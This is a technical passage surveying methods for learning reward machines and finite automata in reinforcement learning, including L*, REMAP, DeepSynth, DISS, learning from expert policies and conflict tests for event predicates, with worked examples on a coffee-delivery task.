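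Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *RM-VLM*. They asked the model Gemma-4-31B to write event predicates and machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and tested whether each machine accepted the same shortest label sequences as an expert's, up to length 15. The machines passed this test in 114 of 120 runs. The other six were malformed, for instance because two transitions could apply at once, which a program can detect without knowing the right answer. When the model received the expert's predicates and wrote a small machine for each independent part of the task, to be combined afterwards, all 120 machines were correct. When it wrote one machine for the whole task, 87 of 120 were correct.

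The predicates were much harder to evaluate on images. The same model served as the labelling function and answered questions such as "is the drawer open?" about each picture. In a simple grid world, 99.6 per cent of its labels were correct. In a simulated robot scene the figure was 85.7 per cent, and for "the window is fully open" only 59 per cent. The window was open in 36 per cent of the frames, so always answering "no" would have been right more often. The effect was largest on a task that required closing the drawer and the window, where agents succeeded in 53 per cent of episodes with the model's labels and 97 per cent with correct ones. (All the agents trained with expert-written machines, so their scores don't test the drafts.)

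Neither ARM-FM nor RM-VLM uses rewards from the environment to correct its machine during training. ARM-FM adds the machine's reward to the environment's, and RM-VLM learns mainly from recordings without rewards. A contradicting trace eventually reveals an error in an advice DFA, but an error in these drafted machines remains unless a critic or a person notices it before training.

### Asking a teacher

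The other way to reduce the number of counterexamples needed is to ask about chosen sequences instead of waiting for them to occur. In Angluin's algorithm, L\*, the learner asks a teacher whether the target DFA accepts a particular string (a membership query) or whether a proposed DFA is equivalent to the target (an equivalence query).

For example, suppose the target DFA accepts a string if the agent has delivered coffee by the end of the string. The learner first asks about the empty string and its one-symbol extensions, *c* and *o*. The teacher answers "no" to all three, so the learner cannot distinguish them and proposes a one-state DFA that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample *co*.

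The learner now adds *co*, its prefixes and all their one-symbol extensions to a table. At first $\varepsilon$ and *c* look the same, since both get "no". But adding *o* to each gives *o* and *co*, which get different answers, so $\varepsilon$ and *c* can't be the same state. The learner therefore adds a column that asks about each string followed by *o*:

| String | Delivered? | Delivered if *o* follows? | State |
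|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | no | no | no coffee |
| *c* | no | yes | coffee fetched |
| *co* | yes | yes | delivered |
| *o* | no | no | no coffee |
| *cc* | no | yes | coffee fetched |
| *coc* | yes | yes | delivered |
| *coo* | yes | yes | delivered |

Rows with the same answers become one state, and the extensions give the transitions. For example, *cc* has the same row as *c*, so another coffee leaves the state unchanged. The teacher confirms that the three-state DFA is correct. The learner used 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. It never had to search for a grouping of the strings, so the NP-completeness of fitting a fixed sample is not an obstacle here.

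### Comparisons instead of values

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) builds on this idea with REMAP, a version of L\* that replaces membership queries with preference queries, in which the teacher says which of two sequences has the higher value or that the values are equal.

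REMAP fills the table with variables instead of answers. In the coffee example, the teacher says that $\varepsilon$, *c* and *o* are equally good, so all three entries become one variable, $v_1$. The table gives one state with output $v_1$, and an SMT solver picks a value for it from the possible outputs, 0 and 1. If it picks 0, the teacher returns *co* as a counterexample, with its correct value, 1. Further comparisons show that *co* is better than *c*, which gives a second variable with $v_2>v_1$. The solver must then set $v_2=1$ and $v_1=0$. The rows separate as they did in L\*, giving the same three states. The solver's problem is much smaller than in the SAT encoding because the table already determines the states and transitions, leaving only the outputs to find.

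Hsiung and colleagues proved that REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher answers equivalence queries exactly. Every failed proposal leads to a new state or settles the value of an output, so a target with $n$ states and $v$ possible outputs takes at most $n+v-1$ equivalence queries, or four in the coffee example. REMAP also makes $O(mn^2\ln(mn^2))$ preference queries, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample.

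With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct machine in all 100 runs on each of 14 office and crafting tasks. It needed about $0.21N\ln N$ preference queries for a table with $N$ different sequences, where L\* would need $N$ membership queries. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons instead of 1,000 values. Below roughly 110 sequences, REMAP needs fewer queries than L\*.

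Answering an equivalence query exactly requires the true machine, so REMAP also works with a teacher that tests each proposed machine on random sequences. To be 95 per cent sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 1 per cent of sequences, the teacher has to check 369 sequences for the first proposal and 577 for the fourth. The 1 per cent is measured on the distribution the teacher samples from, and a trained agent may produce very different sequences. In the experiments, the learned machines matched the true ones more often as the number of samples grew.

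### Two kinds of trust

Advice requires someone who can use the available event predicates to state a general rule about where rewards cannot occur. The rule may be incomplete. It may also be wrong, as long as the environment provides rewards that can expose the error, but the agent can lose a lot of time before that happens.

A teacher has to judge sequences, including ones the agent has never executed. If every coffee episode ends at the first delivery, four of the 11 strings in the L\* example (*coc*, *coo*, *coco* and *cooo*) cannot occur. The agent can't answer queries about them by acting, and a person might reasonably reply that the question makes no sense. REMAP's comparisons are also difficult because they concern the reward at the last step of each sequence, whereas a person would more naturally compare whole runs.

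Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP with a program as the teacher. The program already had the true reward machine, so it never made a mistake, and the guarantees assume a teacher like this. AdvisoRL can delete a DFA that the rewards contradict, but REMAP cannot discard an answer once the teacher has given it. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

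## Learning from traces and demonstrations that carry no rewards

In the loops described so far, a reward, a marker or a teacher exposed the learner's mistakes. Recordings of an expert often contain none of these. Suppose a person fetches coffee and takes it to the office on three days, and the learner receives only the label sequences *co*, *cco* and *oco*.

If the learner treats these demonstrations as positive strings and has no negative ones, the smallest consistent DFA has one state. That state is final and both labels lead back to it, so the DFA accepts every string, including *o* and *oo*. In the SAT formula, the only clauses about final states are of the form $x(w,q)\rightarrow f(q)$, and the solver can satisfy them all by making every $f$ true. More demonstrations would only add clauses of the same form. Reward machines have the same problem. Without recorded rewards, the formula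 has no output clauses, so a one-state machine fits any set of label sequences.

Rejecting every string that no expert has demonstrated also fails, because it leads back to the prefix tree. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no single learner can identify every regular language (a set of strings that some DFA accepts) from positive examples alone, even if it eventually sees all of them. The learner therefore needs a further assumption under which successful traces are evidence against some machines.

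### Forbidding what the traces never show

One such assumption is that a short label sequence that never occurs in the traces is impossible. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to traces that an agent records while exploring, often before it has found any reward. Its automaton may have missing transitions, and it rejects a label sequence only if the sequence leads to one of them. The formula therefore requires at most one next state for each state and label, instead of exactly one.

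The user sets two lengths. One is the window length. With a window of three, the program takes every run of three consecutive labels in the traces and requires the automaton to be able to follow each distinct one. Two distinct labels allow only eight different windows of this length, so even a trace of 10,000 labels adds at most eight requirements. But the automaton doesn't have to reproduce connections between events too far apart to fit in one window. A longer window preserves more of these connections but makes the formula larger.

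The second length controls what the program forbids. Once the solver has found an automaton, the program lists all the label sequences of, say, length two that it allows. Any pair that never occurs in the traces becomes a new constraint. To forbid label $\ell'$ directly after $\ell$, the formula needs the clause

$$\lnot d(p,\ell,q)\lor\lnot d(q,\ell',r)$$

for all states $p$, $q$ and $r$. The solver then searches again and adds a state if no automaton of the current size is left.

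Take the traces *cco* and *oco*. A single state with loops on $c$ and $o$ can follow both, but it also allows *oo*, which neither trace contains. After the program forbids *oo*, one state is no longer enough. Two states are, for example in this automaton:

| State | On $c$ | On $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ (initial) | stay in $v_0$ | go to $v_1$ |
| $v_1$ | go to $v_0$ | no transition |

This automaton is no longer trivial, but it is useless for the coffee task. Its state records whether the last event was a visit to the office, while the task requires tracking whether the agent has fetched coffee. The automaton also wrongly forbids entering the office twice in a row, which is possible but didn't happen in these two traces.

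Mistakes of this kind are likely whenever a legal pair is rare. A pair that occurs independently at each position with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from 1,000 positions and a 0.7 per cent chance of being missing from 5,000. Forbidding longer sequences makes the problem worse, because there are more of them and each one is rarer. A learner should therefore be able to withdraw a ban when the missing sequence turns up, whereas JIRP never has to withdraw a counterexample.

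The assumption is more reasonable for exploration than for demonstrations, because an agent that moves at random will eventually do everything the environment allows. An expert avoids whatever is pointless, so *oo* may be missing from its traces because it is impossible, forbidden or merely a waste of time.

Hasanbeig and colleagues use the automaton as memory for a reinforcement learning agent and to guide its exploration, so the automaton doesn't have to describe the reward exactly. They report that in tests that included the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their agent needed about a hundredth as many training iterations as existing methods. This is evidence that knowing the usual order of events helps an agent, even if the automaton sometimes forbids too much.

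### Scoring a task by how well it explains the expert

An expert's choices contain more information than the order of events if the learner knows what else the expert could have done. Suppose the coffee station is three steps to the left of the starting cell and the office is one step to the right. An expert who walks to the coffee station and then to the office takes seven steps, when going directly to the office would take one. This would be very strange behavior if the task were only to reach the office.

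Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) built a search on this idea in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS. It takes one or two demonstrations and a model of the environment. For each candidate DFA, a planner computes how an expert would act if its task were to produce a string the DFA accepts, and then how probable the actual demonstrations would be. DISS looks for a DFA with low energy, which is the number of bits needed to describe the DFA plus the number needed to describe the demonstrations, given that the expert was pursuing that task. An event of probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so less probable demonstrations add more to the energy.

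For a rough calculation, suppose that an expert with a goal makes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30, and that an expert whose task accepts everything moves at random. (DISS uses a maximum-entropy planner, which calculates these probabilities from the task.) Describe a DFA by listing the next state for each state and label, plus one bit per state for whether it is final. The seven-step demonstration then gives these energies:

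| Task | Bits for the DFA | Bits for the demonstration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything (1 state) | 1.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Reach the office (2 states) | 6.0 | 15.3 | 21.3 |
| Coffee, then office (3 states) | 12.5 | 1.1 | 13.6 |

The correct DFA is the largest of the three, but it makes the demonstration so much less surprising that it has the lowest energy. A second demonstration of the same kind would widen the energy gap between it and the one-state DFA from 1.4 bits to more than 14. More demonstrations do help here, because each one adds to the energy of a wrong task.

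There are infinitely many DFAs, so DISS can't score them all. It guesses labelled examples instead. Suppose the current candidate is "reach the office", and the planner predicted that the expert would have walked straight to the right. The expert didn't, so DISS may guess that the string *o* is negative. It then passes its guesses to an ordinary DFA learner, such as the SAT-based ones from earlier sections, which returns a small DFA that is consistent with them. DISS scores the new candidate, guesses again and keeps the DFAs with the lowest energy.

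DISS uses guessed examples to guide its search and can drop them later. It doesn't have to label a demonstration as positive, since an expert in a windy or slippery environment may fail. However, the method needs an accurate model of the environment and has to solve a planning problem for each candidate. If the planner models a careful expert and the real one wanders, DISS will try to explain the wandering as part of the task.

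### Several small automata instead of one

The energy also depends on how the program describes a task. Many tasks combine independent requirements, such as "coffee, then office" and "letter, then post box". A DFA for either requirement has three states, but a single DFA for both needs nine because it has to track every combination. Four such requirements would need 81 states in one DFA, but only 12 in total across four separate DFAs.

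Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, learn a set of DFAs that accepts a string only if every member accepts it. The SAT formula has a separate copy of the variables for each DFA. Every DFA must accept every positive string, and at least one must reject each negative string. (One sentence in the paper has all the DFAs reject a negative string, but the clauses correctly require only one to.) Accepting and rejecting nodes, which can't share a state when learning a single DFA, may share one here as long as a different DFA rejects the negative string. Meng and colleagues later sped up this kind of learning.

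"Smallest" is less clear for a set of DFAs than for a single one. A pair of DFAs with three states each and a pair with two and four states may both fit, and neither pair is smaller in both positions. Lauffer and colleagues return every solution that no other solution beats in this sense. Their search starts with one state in each DFA and adds one state to one DFA at a time. It stops following a branch once it finds a solution, and skips any combination of sizes at least as large as a known solution in every position. They proved that this finds all the unbeaten combinations.

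The extra search is expensive. With ten examples, two symbols and a limit of ten minutes, the program handled tasks with up to 11 DFAs, and with four symbols up to eight. With four symbols and two DFAs, it could use up to 190 examples. Learning a single DFA scaled better throughout. (They continued until all ten random seeds ran out of time, so some runs probably failed below these limits too.)

These limits are high enough for DISS. Lauffer and colleagues repeated an experiment from the DISS paper, in which an agent moves on a grid where wind sometimes pushes it south. The agent must reach a goal cell and avoid a hazard, and if it touches a third kind of cell, it must touch a fourth kind before reaching the goal. DISS with decompositions found exactly this task from two demonstrations and fewer than 60 guessed examples. The original version had found a single DFA that allowed a sequence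 of visits the task forbids. Both versions took about the same time, and spent most of it guessing examples rather than solving SAT formulas.

The two versions saw the same demonstrations, so the difference in their results came from the description language. Counting bits per component favors tasks that break into independent parts, as this one does. The same preference could lead DISS to infer the wrong task when the right one is simple to describe as a single DFA but awkward to describe as a combination.

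### Comparing what the expert does after different histories

DISS checks whether the whole demonstration fits a candidate task. A learner can also get constraints without first proposing a task, by comparing the expert's actions on different visits to the same cell. If the actions differ, something in the history must explain the difference. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) encodes this observation as SAT clauses.

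They assume that the expert knows the current state $u$ of the reward machine and chooses actions with probabilities $\pi(a\mid s,u)$. The learner sees the environment state $s$ and the history $w$ of labels, but not $u$. What it can observe is the prefix tree policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities for each attainable history $w$ and each environment state $s$ where that history can end. If $\delta^*(u_0,w)$ is the machine state after reading all of $w$, then

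$$\pi_{\mathrm{PTP}}(a\mid s,w)=\pi\big(a\mid s,\delta^*(u_0,w)\big).$$

If two histories $w$ and $w'$ led to the same machine state, the right-hand side would be the same for both. So if the action probabilities in some $s$ differ, the histories must end in different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. With the run variables from the earlier formula, each pair adds one clause per state:

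$$\lnot x(w,q)\lor\lnot x(w',q)\qquad\text{for every state } q.$$

These clauses replace the output clauses, and the rest of the formula can stay the same. (Shehab and colleagues express the same condition with a matrix of unknown transitions for each label, and multiply the matrices along each history.) A single negative example is enough to rule out the one-state machine.

The argument works in only one direction. Two histories may belong to different machine states even if the expert acts identically after both, so the formula contains no clause that forces them into the same state. The method merges histories by preferring the smallest machine.

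### The coffee task without rewards

A small version of the coffee task has three cells in a row, with the coffee station on the left, the office on the right and the agent starting in the middle. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. As before, the label sequence omits visits to the middle cell, and the true machine gives a reward only for the first delivery.

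Shehab and colleagues assume an expert that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,u_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how random the choice is. The expert therefore prefers good actions but never takes one action with certainty. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, the values in their experiments, solving the equations for the three cells gives these probabilities in the middle cell:

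| History | True machine state | Left, to the coffee | Right, to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $u_0$ | 56% | 44% |
| *o* | $u_0$ | 56% | 44% |
| *c* | $u_1$ | 40% | 60% |
| *co* | $u_2$ | 50% | 50% |

In the same cell, the expert tends to move left before it has coffee and right once it has it. After the delivery it has nothing left to gain, so it moves at random. Because the histories $\varepsilon$, *c* and *co* lead to different behavior in that cell, they need three different machine states, and the learner can rule out two-state machines without seeing any rewards.

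Eight more pairs determine the other four of a three-state machine's six transitions. The history *o* differs from *c* and *co*, so $o$ leads from $u_0$ back to $u_0$. The history *cc* differs from $\varepsilon$ and *co*, so $c$ keeps the machine in $u_1$. Both *coc* and *coo* differ from $\varepsilon$ and *c*, so $c$ and $o$ each keep the machine in $u_2$.

The clauses determine the transitions but not the rewards. Shehab and colleagues recover the rewards in a second step with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would make the observed behavior optimal. They combine the learned machine with a model of the environment and let the reward depend only on the machine state and the label.

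The learner needs the expert's randomness here. A perfectly efficient expert would go left once and then right twice. It would never produce *o* or *cc*, so the learner could not compare the expert's behavior after those histories. A maximum-entropy expert takes every action with positive probability, so every attainable history eventually occurs.

### How long the histories must be

The learner can only compare histories up to some length $l$, which Shehab and colleagues call the depth. In the three-cell example, histories of two events would leave both transitions out of $u_2$ undetermined, so nine tables would remain possible. With histories of three events, only one table remains possible.

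Behavior can't always identify the true machine, even with unlimited depth. Shehab and colleagues therefore call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal maximum-entropy policies produce the same prefix tree policy in the given environment. Their identification theorem concerns a true machine with at most $u_{\max}$ states and an environment with $|S|$ states. If the learner has the exact prefix tree policy to a depth of

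$$l\geq |S|\,u_{\max}^2,$$

the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof removes loops from each of two histories, much as Corazza and colleagues removed them from counterexamples. Suppose a learned machine satisfies all the constraints up to depth $l$ but sends two longer histories to the same state, although the expert acts differently after them. Removing the loops brings both histories within depth $l$ without changing the environment and machine states they end in. The formula therefore already contained a clause requiring the machine to send the shortened histories to different states, which contradicts the assumption that it satisfies all the constraints.

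For the office grid with 108 cells and three machine states, the required depth is again 972 steps, but this condition is much harder to meet than the one on episode length. The learner needs the exact action probabilities after every attainable history up to that depth, and just two labels can produce more than a million histories of length 20. So the theorem guarantees that a finite amount of information is enough, but that amount is usually too large to obtain.

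In practice, the learner can stop much earlier and check the result by listing every solution of the formula. If the solutions are all renamed copies of one machine, longer histories can't lead to a different machine of that size.

### Depths, constraints and surviving machines

Shehab and colleagues tested this with exact action probabilities on four tasks. In the patrol task, an agent visits four rooms in a fixed order, and a variant adds a hallway between the rooms. In the stacking tasks, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles and must build certain stacks in order. The table also lists the depth the theorem would require, and it counts renamed copies of a machine as one.

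| Task | Environment states | Depth used | Depth in the theorem | Negative examples | Solver time | Machines left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 6 | 256 | 168,341 | 6.97 s | 1 |
| Patrol, repeats removed | 16 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 0.81 s | 1 |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | 2.86 s | 1 |
| Stack in order | 60 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 0.56 s | 1 |
| Stack and avoid | 60 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | 0.48 s | over 1,000 solutions |

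Depths far below the theorem's were enough to identify the machine in the patrol tasks and the first stacking task. The hallway grid has fewer cells than the original patrol grid but needs longer histories, because the agent must pass through the hallway between any two rooms. The shortest history that reaches the last machine state has five labels instead of three.

The second row assumes that repeating a label never changes the machine state, which the clause $d(p,\ell,q)\rightarrow d(q,\ell,q)$ enforces. The learner can then treat *cco* and *co* as the same history and keep only the shortest version of each pair. This reduced the number of negative examples by a factor of 23. The solver also ran faster, but most of the time saved was in building the formula. The assumption holds for the coffee machine but not for Xu and colleagues' vehicle, which has to stop at an intersection for exactly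 one step.

In the last row's task, the robot has to build stack *a* and then stack *b* without building stack *d* on the way. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every later step, and if it builds *d*, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random. Its behavior is therefore the same after success and failure, and more than a thousand solutions with four states fit it.

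The search for the smallest machine stops at three states, where the only remaining machine merges success and failure into one state. This machine can still explain the expert's behavior perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so a machine that gives 10 once for *b* and 0.2 once for *d* leads to the same choices. The merged state does no harm for imitating the expert in this environment. But someone reading the machine to find out when the task has failed would not find a failure state, which the automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do have.

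### When there are only finitely many demonstrations

A real learner has action counts instead of exact probabilities, and two sets of counts almost always differ a little by chance. If it treated every difference as a negative example, it would soon separate histories that lead to the same machine state and exclude the true machine. Missing a negative example only leaves extra candidate machines, so the learner should accept a pair of histories as a negative example only when their counts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

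Shehab and colleagues cite an inequality, published by Tsachy Weissman and co-authors in 2003, that gives one way to set the threshold. In the three-cell example, suppose each estimate must be within its error margin with a probability of 95 per cent, and the learner accepts a pair only if the difference exceeds the sum of the two margins. The learner then needs about 300 visits to the middle cell after each history to separate *c* from $\varepsilon$, and about 2,000 to separate *co* from $\varepsilon$, where the probabilities are 50 and 56 per cent.

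*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the journal version, extends the results to demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues simulated experts on the two stacking tasks, with 20 steps per demonstration, and counted the remaining solutions. They counted renamed copies of a machine separately, so two solutions represent a single machine.

| Demonstrations | Stack in order: negative examples | Solutions | Stack and avoid: negative examples | Solutions |
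|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | – | 24 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 130 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 | – | – |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 4,771 | 4 |

The first few thousand demonstrations remove most of the wrong machines, but excluding the last one can take far more. In the first task, 5,000 demonstrations left the true machine and one other, which differed in a single transition. Separating them took between 100,000 and a million demonstrations. In the second task, a million were not enough to exclude the last wrong machine, which doesn't change state when the robot builds the forbidden stack. The learner could rule it out only if the robot built that stack and later returned to the first stack often enough to show that it now acts at random. A robot moving blocks at random rarely gets back to one particular configuration out of 60.

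More demonstrations of the same kind are therefore an inefficient way to determine the last transition. Only two machines are left, so a person can inspect them and choose one, or ask the expert to start from the configuration that would distinguish them.

Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to reach three poses. They rounded the joint angles to 10 degrees and the angular velocities to 0.25 radians per second, which still gave about 17.4 million environment states. Even for a machine with two states, the theorem would require histories of nearly 70 million labels, but each run lasted 160 steps. Their expert was a neural network trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so it only approximated the behavior the theory assumes.

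Shehab and colleagues' last data set consists of recordings of real mice in a labyrinth. The mice never visited most of the states in the model, and about 92 per cent of the estimated action probabilities were zero. A maximum-entropy expert takes every action with a probability above zero, so they raised all the probabilities to at least 0.05 before estimating the rewards. The estimated rewards therefore depend partly on choices that none of the recorded mice made.

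## Deciding whether a failed trace calls for new predicates or new transitions

Apart from the language models that draft event predicates before training, the learners described so far treat their labels as fixed. When a trace contradicts the hypothesis machine, they change its transitions, rewards or number of states. But suppose the agent fetches coffee, walks into the office and gets no reward, although the hypothesis machine predicted 1. The hypothesis may lack a rule, such as that an earlier visit to the office spoils the delivery. Or its rules may be right and the label misleading, because the coffee machine was out of order and the agent arrived with an empty cup. If rewards are deterministic, a check that needs no SAT solver can sometimes distinguish the two cases.

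### The conflict test

Two traces conflict if they begin with the same label sequence $\ell_1\ldots\ell_j$ but have different rewards at step $j$. A reward machine consistent with the sample exists if and only if no two traces in the sample conflict.

A reward machine is deterministic, so on two traces with the same first $j$ labels, it passes through the same states up to step $j$ and outputs the same reward at that step. If the recorded rewards differ there, the machine gets at least one of them wrong, however many states it has.

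Conversely, if the sample contains no conflict, the prefix tree from which Xu and colleagues start merging states is a reward machine that reproduces the whole sample. Traces that share a prefix agree on the reward at its end, so each branch has a single output. Transitions and outputs that the sample doesn't determine can take any values.

So if two traces conflict, extra states cannot help, and the predicates have to change. If none do, new transitions or extra states can always absorb the failed trace. (Random errors in the rewards also produce conflicts, which is why the test assumes that there are none.)

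The test walks each trace down the prefix tree once and compares rewards at every node, so a thousand traces of 50 labels need at most 50,000 comparisons. It should run before the solver, because an unsatisfiable formula does not distinguish the two problems. If no four-state machine fits, the task may need a fifth state, or there may be no machine of any size that fits.

JIRP stores only counterexamples, so its sample may at first lack one trace of a conflicting pair. This delays the test but doesn't prevent it. Once one of the two traces is in the sample, every later hypothesis machine reproduces it, so the other trace becomes a counterexample the next time it occurs.

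The test can prove predicates inadequate but not adequate. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, require labels to preserve enough information about every history to determine the reward and whether the episode ends. A sample contains only some histories, so it may lack a pair that has the same labels but differs in reward or termination.

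### A second coffee machine

Suppose the office has a second coffee machine that dispenses nothing. The predicate $c$, "the agent is at the coffee station", is true at both machines. The sample already contains $t_2$, the string *co* with rewards 0, 1, which the agent recorded at the working machine. The agent then visits the broken machine, walks to the office and produces $t_5$, the string *co* with rewards 0, 0.

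These traces conflict at the second step. Whatever state $p$ the machine reaches after $c$, $t_2$ requires $o(p,o,1)$ and $t_5$ requires $o(p,o,0)$, so the SAT formula is unsatisfiable for every $k$.

To repair the predicates, the learner has to go back to the environment steps behind the labels. Let $e_1,\ldots,e_j$ be the steps of the first run up to the conflict and $e'_1,\ldots,e'_j$ those of the second. A new labelling function $L'$ must give the runs different labels somewhere along the way:

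$$L'(e_1)\neq L'(e'_1)\;\lor\;\cdots\;\lor\;L'(e_j)\neq L'(e'_j).$$

A difference after step $j$ would come too late to explain the reward at step $j$. (If the traces omit eventless steps, a new predicate that is true at one of those steps can also separate the runs.)

For $t_2$ and $t_5$, either the two coffee machines must get different labels or the two visits to the office must. If labels depend only on the agent's cell, the second option is impossible, because both runs end in the same cell. But labels may instead depend on the whole step, including the direction of travel. If the first run entered the office from the west and the second from the north, splitting $o$ by direction would also satisfy the constraint. That would be the wrong repair, and one more run can show it. If the agent uses the working machine, enters the office from the north and earns 1, that run conflicts with $t_5$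 even after $o$ has been split.

The right repair replaces $c$ with two predicates, $c_1$ for the working machine and $c_2$ for the broken one. The traces become $c_1o$ with rewards 0, 1 and $c_2o$ with rewards 0, 0, which no longer conflict. Splitting a predicate never creates a new conflict, since label sequences that differed before still differ afterwards. A learner that only splits predicates therefore needs one constraint for each conflicting pair and doesn't have to recheck the other pairs.

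*Automata learning through counterexample guided abstraction refinement* applies the same principle to models of software components. An abstraction groups many concrete events into a few abstract ones. If the component then appears to behave nondeterministically, the abstraction is too coarse, and the learner refines it.

### What the split costs

The true reward machine still has three states. $c_1$ takes over the old transitions of $c$, and $c_2$ should leave the reward machine in its current state. But the sample doesn't yet determine the transitions for $c_2$, because $t_5$ rules out only a transition from $u_0$ to $u_1$. $c_2$ could still lead from $u_0$ to $u_2$, which would mean that one visit to the broken machine spoils the task. The agent can refute that by visiting the broken machine, then the working one, then the office, and earning a reward of 1 at the end.

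Going from two labels to three raises the number of possible three-state tables from 46,656 to about 10 million, so it is better to split labels only as far as the conflicts require. Giving each of the 108 cells its own predicate from the start would avoid most conflicts, but the learner would then have to learn separately what every cell does in every state of the reward machine. In an office with ten working coffee machines, for example, it would have to learn ten times that getting coffee counts toward the task.

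The label sequences of $t_2$ and $t_5$ are identical, so the learner also needs the recorded positions. It can then apply the same test to the recordings. If two runs agree in every recorded position and action but earn different rewards, no labelling function over those recordings can separate them. Either the recordings lack something that affects the reward, such as whether any beans are left, or the reward is random.

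A person can choose the split for a single pair, but with many pairs, each constraint can be met in several ways, and a choice that resolves one pair may leave another in conflict. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses a SAT solver to find the labels and transitions together.

### Failures that new transitions absorb

The order in which runs happen can hide a missing predicate. Traces $t_1$ to $t_4$ were all recorded at the working coffee machine. If the first trip to the broken one begins with a visit to the office, the agent produces *oco* with rewards 0, 0, 0. No other trace begins with *oc*, so there is no conflict, and three states are still enough. The solver can return the true reward machine with one transition changed, so that $o$ leads from $u_0$ to $u_2$. In this reward machine, once the agent enters the office without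 coffee, no later delivery earns a reward.

Next, the agent enters the office twice, uses the working coffee machine and delivers the coffee, producing the trace *ooco* with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. This contradicts the new reward machine, but again there is no conflict. The solver can now let $o$ lead from $u_2$ back to $u_0$. The first coffee then counts only if the agent has visited the office an even number of times beforehand. An engineer would find this rule absurd, but it fits all six traces and needs no extra state. The conflict appears only when the agent repeats *oco* with the working coffee machine and earns 0, 0, 1.

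A small reward machine can fit every trace even when the predicates are wrong, so an agent that wants to find conflicts early has to look for them. After a surprising failure, it can try to produce the same label sequence by moving through different cells. If the reward changes, the predicates are at fault. If the reward stays the same over several different routes, a missing transition becomes the more plausible explanation.

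Eventless steps also affect this test. If the traces include them, a run that reaches the office after seven steps and one that takes nine have different label sequences, so they can't conflict, and a machine could distinguish them by timing instead of by the missing coffee. When elapsed time is irrelevant to the task, leaving these steps out makes the test more sensitive.

### Predicates with uncertain locations

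Sometimes the learner has the right predicates but lacks information about where they are true. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) extended JIRP to this case. For each cell and predicate, the agent keeps a probability $b$ that the predicate is true there. It labels the cell with all predicates whose probability is at least 0.5.

The agent updates these probabilities with an imperfect sensor. Let $O_T$ be the probability that the sensor reports the predicate when it is true, and $O_F$ the probability that it does so when it is false. After a positive report, Bayes' rule gives

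$$b'=\frac{b\,O_T}{b\,O_T+(1-b)\,O_F}.$$

After a negative report, $1-O_T$ and $1-O_F$ replace $O_T$ and $O_F$. Suppose $O_T=0.9$ and $O_F=0.2$, and the agent starts with $b=0.5$ for coffee at a tea station. One false positive report raises $b$ to 0.82, so the agent labels the cell $c$. A negative report then lowers $b$ to 0.36, and the agent removes the label. The order of the reports doesn't affect the final value of $b$. If $O_T$ and $O_F$ are equal, the reports are uninformative and $b$ never changes.

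The algorithm keeps two copies of this belief. It updates one after every step but takes its labels from the other, which stays fixed. Otherwise the same cell could have one label early in the sample and another later, and the traces could conflict for reasons unrelated to the task. At the end of each episode, the algorithm compares the two copies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the divergence reaches a threshold, the updated copy replaces the fixed one.

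All the stored traces then have outdated labels. Verginis and colleagues' algorithm empties the sample, resets the value functions and the hypothesis machine, and starts collecting counterexamples again under the new labels. Relabelling the old traces would preserve more experience. An agent that had stored its positions could look each one up in the new belief and infer a machine from the relabelled traces immediately. Discarding the traces loses little experience if the belief settles early, as it did in the experiments.

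### A machine that may grow without bound

A correct reward machine may not exist while the agent's belief is wrong. Verginis and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of two rows and five columns. The top row has coffee in its second cell, and the bottom row has obstacles in its second and third cells and the office in its fourth. The agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle, but it wrongly believes that the fourth cell of the top row also contains an obstacle.

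From the coffee, the agent can go right, right and down, which takes it through the imaginary obstacle and earns 1. It can also go right, down and right, which takes it through a real obstacle and earns 0. Both routes have the same labels: coffee, nothing, obstacle, office. The single wrong label creates a conflict. (Verginis and colleagues use a second route that crosses both real obstacles. Its labels match those of the first only if repeated labels and eventless steps are left out.)

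They warn that inference under such a belief might take very long and produce an arbitrarily large machine, because the machine it is searching for doesn't exist. If the conflicting runs are already in the sample, the SAT problem is unsatisfiable for every $k$ and the search never ends. If they aren't, the machine may keep growing to fit each new apparent exception.

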